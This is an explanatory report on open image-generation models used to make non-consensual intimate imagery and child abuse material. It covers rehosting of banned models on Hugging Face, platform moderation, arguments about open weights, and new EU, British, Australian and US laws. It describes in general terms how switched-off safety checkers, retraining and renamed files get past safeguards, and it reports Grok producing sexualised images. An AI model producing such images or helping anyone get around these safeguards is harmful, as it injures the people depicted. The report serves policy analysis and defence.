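Hawkins and colleagues found just under 200 models of real people on Hugging Face in December 2024. They left out models with few downloads and searched only for certain words in the names, so the real number was probably higher. But 404 Media matched its 5,000 models to ones deleted from Civitai, so the later total was not simply the result of a better search.

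The volunteers kept a separate index that matched the files' generic new names to the old ones, so some people could still identify the files.

Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files, again from harmful models of every kind, to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. Four-fifths of these collections had no description or a blank one. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad content, and users are unlikely to report a collection if they can't tell what is in it. But 424 accounts are few enough for a company to review manually.

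### How long Hugging Face took

404 Media published its findings in July 2025, and Hugging Face did not respond to its questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still on Hugging Face more than a week later. Tousignant told Transformer that the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked people to report any they found.

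Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed some of them but had not banned the uploaders, and a brief search turned up many more models from the same accounts. One of the models Transformer reported was designed to generate sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the sample pictures. It had been on the site for almost five months, since well before Civitai's ban.

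That model was gone when Transformer returned to the subject a year later. Hugging Face had also removed some or all of the content of the other users from the first investigation, though most of them still seemed to have accounts. Hugging Face removed some models soon after receiving their exact addresses, while similar ones were still available a year later.

Hugging Face could probably have acted faster by checking its files against the fingerprints a reporter had used to find thousands of copies. By July 2026, EU and British regulators were scrutinizing the company over the image-editing tools in the AI Forensics audit, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

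Many makers had moved from Civitai to a rival, Tensor.Art, but in July 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Tensor.Art announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic models and models of celebrities. 404 Media concluded in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* that makers of such models were running out of easy places to host their work.

### What became harder to get

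| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION-5B | Civitai's models of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went | One model, from its original page | A dataset of links and captions | At least 50,000 models |
| Who removed it | Runway, in August 2024 | LAION, in December 2023 | Civitai, in May 2025 |
| Stated reason | Retirement of old research | Safety | Payment partners and new laws |
| When copies appeared | They were on other sites before the removal | Unknown; Thorn found one in 2024 | Copying began before the ban; more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face by July |
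| What became harder to get | Very little | The uncleaned dataset | Models that nobody had saved, and copies for anyone without the index |

The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the least effect, because other sites already hosted the model and millions of people had downloaded it. Software that fetched it from Runway's page would have needed a new address, a small inconvenience for most users.

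Civitai's ban made more difference because most of the models it deleted were obscure. The "celebrity" models averaged about 430 downloads, while the 100 most popular averaged more than 14,000. If one download in 10,000 led someone to share the file, the formula for how files spread would give a model with 430 downloads a 4% chance of reappearing and one with 14,000 a 75% chance. That rate is invented, and volunteers who copy in bulk can save obscure models too, but the calculation suggests that the ban removed models of little-known people more effectively than models of film stars.

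The ban had some immediate effect on the people who made NCII. One prolific maker complained in a chat group that the removals "really affect me". Maiberg expected the ban to hamper such people significantly but not for long, because the models' original makers could upload them elsewhere. They could also train new models, which takes little work when the model is an adapter. Few people could afford to train a replacement for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but nobody needed to because so many copies were available.

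The original LAION-5B became harder to get and less useful to anyone looking for abuse images. It contains links rather than pictures, so when a website takes down an illegal image, the link to it stops working in every copy of the dataset, including those LAION does not control. But a model already trained on that image keeps whatever it learned from it.

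## Whether safeguards and removals still help once copies exist

Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the model remained available to anyone who looked for it. This seems to support what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards come too late once a capable model is in circulation. They reject the argument, but it is stronger than their short summary suggests.

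### The argument that it is too late

Capable generators without effective safeguards already exist, and people can modify them and share the results. A developer who filters a new model's training data spends money to do so, may end up with a worse model, and may lose users, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Anyone who wants abusive images picks a different model, so the filtering disadvantages the developer and its lawful users without helping victims.

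The argument can be made more precise. Suppose a person could get an abusive image by any of $k$ routes, and route $i$ takes an amount of effort $c_i$. People take the easiest route, so the effort that matters is

$$c=\min(c_1,c_2,\dots,c_k)$$

Someone gets the image if $c$, the effort required by the easiest route, is less than the effort they are willing to make. A developer who makes one route harder therefore changes who gets the image only if that route was the easiest.

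Suppose someone can make a harmful image in five minutes on a website, in an hour with a program they install, or in a day by retraining a well-protected model. If that model's developer makes retraining take a month, the change won't stop anyone, because people were already using the faster methods.

But the argument can fail even in this example. If the website closes, the easiest remaining route takes an hour, which is enough to stop a schoolboy who would spend only ten minutes, but not someone prepared to spend a week. The formula also requires that people know every route and find the results equally good, which is often untrue.

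### Casual offenders

Kamachee and colleagues reply by appealing to harm reduction, which means making a harmful activity rarer or less damaging when nobody can eliminate it. They cite research on bullying in schools to support their view that many offenders are teenagers, but do not say what share are minors.

There is better evidence that many people prefer ready-made services. Kamachee and colleagues report that Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, counted more than 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in September 2023. Some may have visited out of curiosity without becoming customers, but action against these providers could still affect a large audience.

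Safeguards can also help in court, because a person who retrained a model to get around its protection can hardly claim that the sexual image was an accident. Kamachee and colleagues add that keeping these tools out of mainstream products prevents people from coming to see them as normal.

They also argue that early decisions have lasting effects, because later developers build on whatever is available first. LAION released its cleaned dataset almost two and a half years after the original, and people still use models trained on the original. This is a good reason to be careful with a new kind of generator, but it also shows that for still images, many of the early decisions have already been made.

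### Whether old copies become obsolete

An unrestricted model from 2022 cannot make a convincing video, so people who want one need a newer model. In January 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation reported that the number of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it had found rose by 26,362%, or about 265-fold, between 2024 and 2025. The increase is so large because the number in 2024 was very small. Still, it suggests that offenders adopted video soon after the models became good enough, and that safeguards in new models matter even while old models circulate.

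Old copies remain dangerous, however. A fake photograph can do serious harm even if a newer model could make a more convincing one, and many harmful models are still based on early versions of Stable Diffusion. Replacing old models also helps only if the newer ones are safer. Alibaba's Wan was more capable than earlier open-weight video generators, and people used it heavily to make sexual videos.

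### The comparison with piracy

Nobody has directly measured how many people give up on making abusive images when it becomes harder. Kamachee and colleagues compare this with digital piracy, where illegal copies are also beyond anyone's control. They cite Smith (2023), who reports for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that legal sales rise by 11 to 14% when search engines remove links to pirated content. They also cite Danaher and colleagues (2017), who found that people moved towards legal sources when search engines ranked pirate sites lower. Determined pirates could still find the files, so inconvenience alone changed what some people did.

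A rise in legal sales does not measure how much piracy fell. If a film has 100 legal buyers and 50 pirates, 12 extra sales could mean that about a quarter of the pirates switched to buying, but if it has 400 pirates, the same increase could mean that only 3% did.

The comparison with piracy is also weak because a pirate who cannot find a film can buy it, but there is no lawful way to get a sexual picture of a classmate who has not agreed to one. Some people who could not get one would settle for ordinary pornography or lose interest, and others would keep looking. The piracy figures cannot show how many would do each.

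Pirates also have to go back for every new film, so removing links continues to affect them. Someone who has downloaded an image generator can use it on any number of victims without visiting the site again. Removing links should therefore deter newcomers more than existing users. The forum research on the 2025 takedowns is more relevant than the piracy evidence, and it is less encouraging because overall activity did not appear to slow.

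A small effect can still be worthwhile. If 11% fewer people made sexual deepfakes, many victims would be spared, even though a film studio might find an 11% improvement disappointing.

### What open release is good for

Much of what outsiders know about the safety of image generators comes from material that developers published. Rando and colleagues could work out what Stable Diffusion's safety checker blocked because they had its code. Stanford researchers found abuse images through LAION-5B because its index was public, whereas outsiders cannot search OpenAI's training data in the same way. Abdalla and colleagues needed a model's weights to test whether it could resist retraining. Kamachee and colleagues, who severely criticize several open-weight developers, list open safety research and a wider distribution of power among the benefits of open release.

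Open weights also help protect privacy, because someone who edits family or medical photographs on their own computer does not have to send them to a company. Small businesses can compete more easily too, since they can build a product without depending on a rival's prices or its decision to keep a service running.

Hosted models are not automatically safer than models released for download. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 7,751 sexualised images that Grok produced in one hour in January 2026, although xAI could have stopped Grok from producing them at any time.

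Broad filters can make models less useful for lawful purposes. Creţu and colleagues' filter for images of children made some models worse at drawing mothers and playgrounds. A nudity filter could affect artists, medical illustrators and adults who want sexual images of themselves. Kamachee and colleagues accept that consensual uses could exist, provided developers of such tools take consent seriously when they collect data.

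These are good reasons not to prohibit open-weight models, but weaker reasons to release one without safeguards. Small businesses rarely need a photo editor that can make clothed people appear nude. Researchers who do need an unprotected model could often get it under contract, although the developer would then decide who was allowed to criticise it.

### What each side could accept

Kamachee and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to filter the training data, protect the trained model against misuse, test it under fine-tuning and publish what they did. They do not want to ban these models. A supporter of open release could probably accept most of this, because the developer does the work before releasing the model and does not have to monitor its users. Black Forest Labs already does much of this.

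That supporter would be more likely to object to liability for anything a stranger later makes from the weights. Staged release could also burden a university laboratory that cannot afford to run a public service for months. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that some of these duties are harder for small developers and academics.

Someone who believes that safeguards and removals no longer help once copies exist could still support penalties for people who make the images and action against the easiest ways to make them, such as websites that undress people in uploaded photographs.

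The hardest disagreement is over a model that is safe when released but that someone can retrain for abuse in an hour. Creţu and colleagues want retraining to cost about as much as training a new model, which no published safeguard has achieved. A law requiring that today would effectively ban capable open-weight models, while a law that ignored retraining would let developers comply with safeguards that retraining could quickly undo.

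### What hosting platforms can do

A hosting platform can act without settling that disagreement, because it controls some of the easiest ways to get these models. In January 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words people commonly use as code for NCII and CSAM, and found more than 26,000 models. The words also have innocent uses, so some of these models may not be abusive, but a platform could start its checks with them.

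| Measure | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screening names, descriptions and sample pictures at upload | Models whose makers advertise them openly | Models with generic names or blank pages |
| Matching files against a list of banned ones | Exact copies, including renamed ones | Files that someone has changed |
| Testing hosted apps automatically | Apps that undress the person in a test picture, whatever they are called | Model files that no app is running, and apps that change after the test |
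| Removing derivatives of a banned model | Derivatives whose makers name the original | Derivatives whose makers conceal it |

Screening at upload requires few resources and would have little effect on honest users. It would have caught few of the renamed models from Civitai, but checking for matching files would have caught many of them.

Automatic testing is the most promising addition because it does not rely on what the uploader writes. AI Forensics published the prototype of its system for testing Spaces on 5 August 2026, and Bouchaud and Semenzin think using it would substantially reduce the risk. A platform would have to repeat the test whenever an app's author changed its code or model.

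Testing models need not take a prohibitive amount of computing. If each test took five minutes, one processor could test 26,000 models in about three months, and 90 processors could do it in a day. To test whether models can produce CSAM, a platform would need legal permission or an indirect method.

Removing derivatives does the most damage to innocent users. A platform that deleted everything based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would also lose the adapters for Chinese ink painting. It could instead start by removing derivatives made for sexual content and give the makers of other derivatives time to move to a safer model.

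When only one platform restricts these tools, people can still get them from others, just as they can when only one developer adds safeguards. In 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, reported that GitHub was hosting software for making sexual deepfakes. Distribution has since shifted towards Civitai and Hugging Face, according to Kamachee and colleagues. If platforms shared lists of banned files, they could block the same files on several sites at once.

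### Questions for Hugging Face

On 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its audit, Senator Hassan wrote to Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. In the letter, which is on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, she asked what review a Space went through before it became public and whether the company had ever tried to filter prompts or scan outputs. She also asked how many tools Hugging Face had identified as capable of making NCII, and how many it had removed.

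Another question is whether Hugging Face, the person running the Space, the model's developer or an outside service provider is responsible for preventing misuse. Hassan also asked how someone shown in such an image could report the tool that made it.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face replied to Hassan's letter by her deadline of 20 August, or at all. The letter requests information, and as the committee's senior minority-party member, Hassan could not compel an answer on her own.

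### The EU ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make CSAM. Both began to apply on 2 December.

A company or person who puts such a system on the EU market breaks the law in either of two situations:

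1. The system is intended to make the prohibited material.
2. The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second situation matters most for general image generators. The regulation's introductory notes list possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training and filters for requests and outputs. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Developers must also consider foreseeable ways to get around them.

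A safety checker that users can simply switch off would probably not be enough, since switching it off is hardly a significant technical modification. Retraining a model on thousands of sexual images probably is one. It is less clear whether loading a ready-made adapter counts, since it takes little skill but adds new weights. How regulators treat adapters could determine how much protection an open-weight developer has to build in.

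The AI Act exempts much open-source software, but not from its prohibitions. It also distinguishes a model from an AI system, since a model needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer might therefore argue that publishing only the weights falls outside the ban, even though the ban covers the same weights running in a Space. The lawmakers evidently expected the ban to apply to some open releases, because they mention such releases when explaining which corrections are reasonable after someone reports misuse. They do not require a developer to correct copies it no longer controls.

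Stan warned in July that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. The adopted text applies to all kinds of AI systems, so someone who publishes a Space for undressing people could be liable. But the ban covers those who put a system on the market, put it into service or use it, and a platform that only stores someone else's Space might not be doing any of these. The EU relies mainly on the Digital Services Act to regulate such platforms.

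According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission used the Digital Services Act on the first day of the ban to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to prevent the spread of these apps. The Commission did not name Hugging Face.

The ban on intimate images covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, but not cartoons or pictures of people in revealing clothes. It would not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made, or a picture edited to remove a woman's hijab. The lawmakers also allowed clothing try-on apps, medical images, and the testing of systems for CSAM where national law permits it.

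### Penalties, and criticism of the ban

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, and many undressing apps may come from companies of about that size. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

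The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. But if the operators are outside Europe and ignore the fines, app stores and search engines may have more influence than the fines.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban before its adoption because existing rules mainly dealt with the spread of images on platforms. They also wanted generators to require a request for consent before depicting any real person. The lawmakers asked for a reliable way to collect consent only for systems intended to make intimate images.

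European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, was more critical. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) calls the prohibitions rushed and argues that the EU should have used the AI Act's existing review process. It also points out that companies can still export AI systems that are prohibited inside the EU. This gap is serious when the product is a file, because a copy sold abroad can easily return to the EU.

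The Commission is collecting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so it may soon officially answer some questions about adapters and bare weights.

### Britain and Australia

Britain has focused more on individual offenders. Making or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been an offence there since early 2026. Parliament has also passed a ban on undressing tools, but it was not yet in force by mid-2026.

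The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce CSAM. The offence covers electronic files made or adapted for that purpose, so it could apply to an adapter on someone's laptop even if they had not used it. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would presumably be lawful, since its developers built it for general use.

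Australia has specific rules for what it calls model distribution platforms, such as Hugging Face and Civitai. A standard in force since December 2024 requires them to set terms against the most serious illegal material, including CSAM, and to act when users break those terms. In November 2025 the eSafety Commissioner announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms to require uploaders to reduce the risk of such misuse. The standard is less useful to adults whose photographs someone has turned into fake nudes, because it concentrates on CSAM, terrorism and other extreme content.

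### The United States

The Take It Down Act, a federal law, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone, real or generated, without their consent. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not regulate image generators or the making of an image that nobody publishes.

Some states regulate the tools. Under Arkansas's Act 827 of April 2025, the state's attorney general can sue the provider or developer of an image generator if someone used the generator to make a deepfake and it lacked "reasonable safeguards". As in the EU, much would depend on whether a court considered a removable checker to be a reasonable safeguard.

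Minnesota's governor signed a ban on undressing tools on 7 May 2026, and it was due to take effect on 1 August. xAI sued shortly before that date, arguing that the law violated freedom of speech. Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to suspend the law, first temporarily and then for the duration of the lawsuit, largely because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He has not decided whether the law is constitutional. Masnick and Moody trace the case in *Nudification stories*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt.

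Masnick dislikes Grok's undressing feature but expects higher courts to strike down the law. The law has no exception for consent and counts the inner thigh as an intimate part. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator, pointed out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini. xAI adds that the law neither protects companies that police misuse nor exempts art or medicine.

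These objections have some merit, because Minnesota has written a narrower law before. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing intimate images without consent, partly because it required intent and had exceptions for protected speech. The EU's ban avoids several of the problems in the newer Minnesota law because it has a consent rule and allows for reasonable safeguards.

### Who the laws reach

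| Law | Developer | Host | App or service | User | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate; unclear for bare weights | Mainly through the Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes, except for purely personal use | No |
| British offences | Yes, for tools made for abuse | Possibly, if it supplies such tools | Yes, for tools made for abuse | Yes | Yes, if made or adapted for CSAM |
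| Take It Down Act | No | Only for images people publish there | Only for images people publish there | Yes, for publishing | No |
| Arkansas's Act 827 | Yes, without reasonable safeguards | Unclear | Yes, without reasonable safeguards | No | No |
| Minnesota's ban | Possibly | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
| Australian standard | Some developers | Yes | Some services | No | No |

The personal-use exception in the EU row comes from the AI Act's definition of a deployer, which covers people and organisations that use an AI system but excludes personal, non-professional use. A man who uses an image generator at home to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph probably isn't breaking the AI Act, but he may be breaking a national criminal law.

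Only the British possession offence applies to the copy itself, and the police must find the file before they can use this offence. They may find it when they seize a suspect's computer for another reason, but they cannot search for a model that someone runs offline and never mentions.
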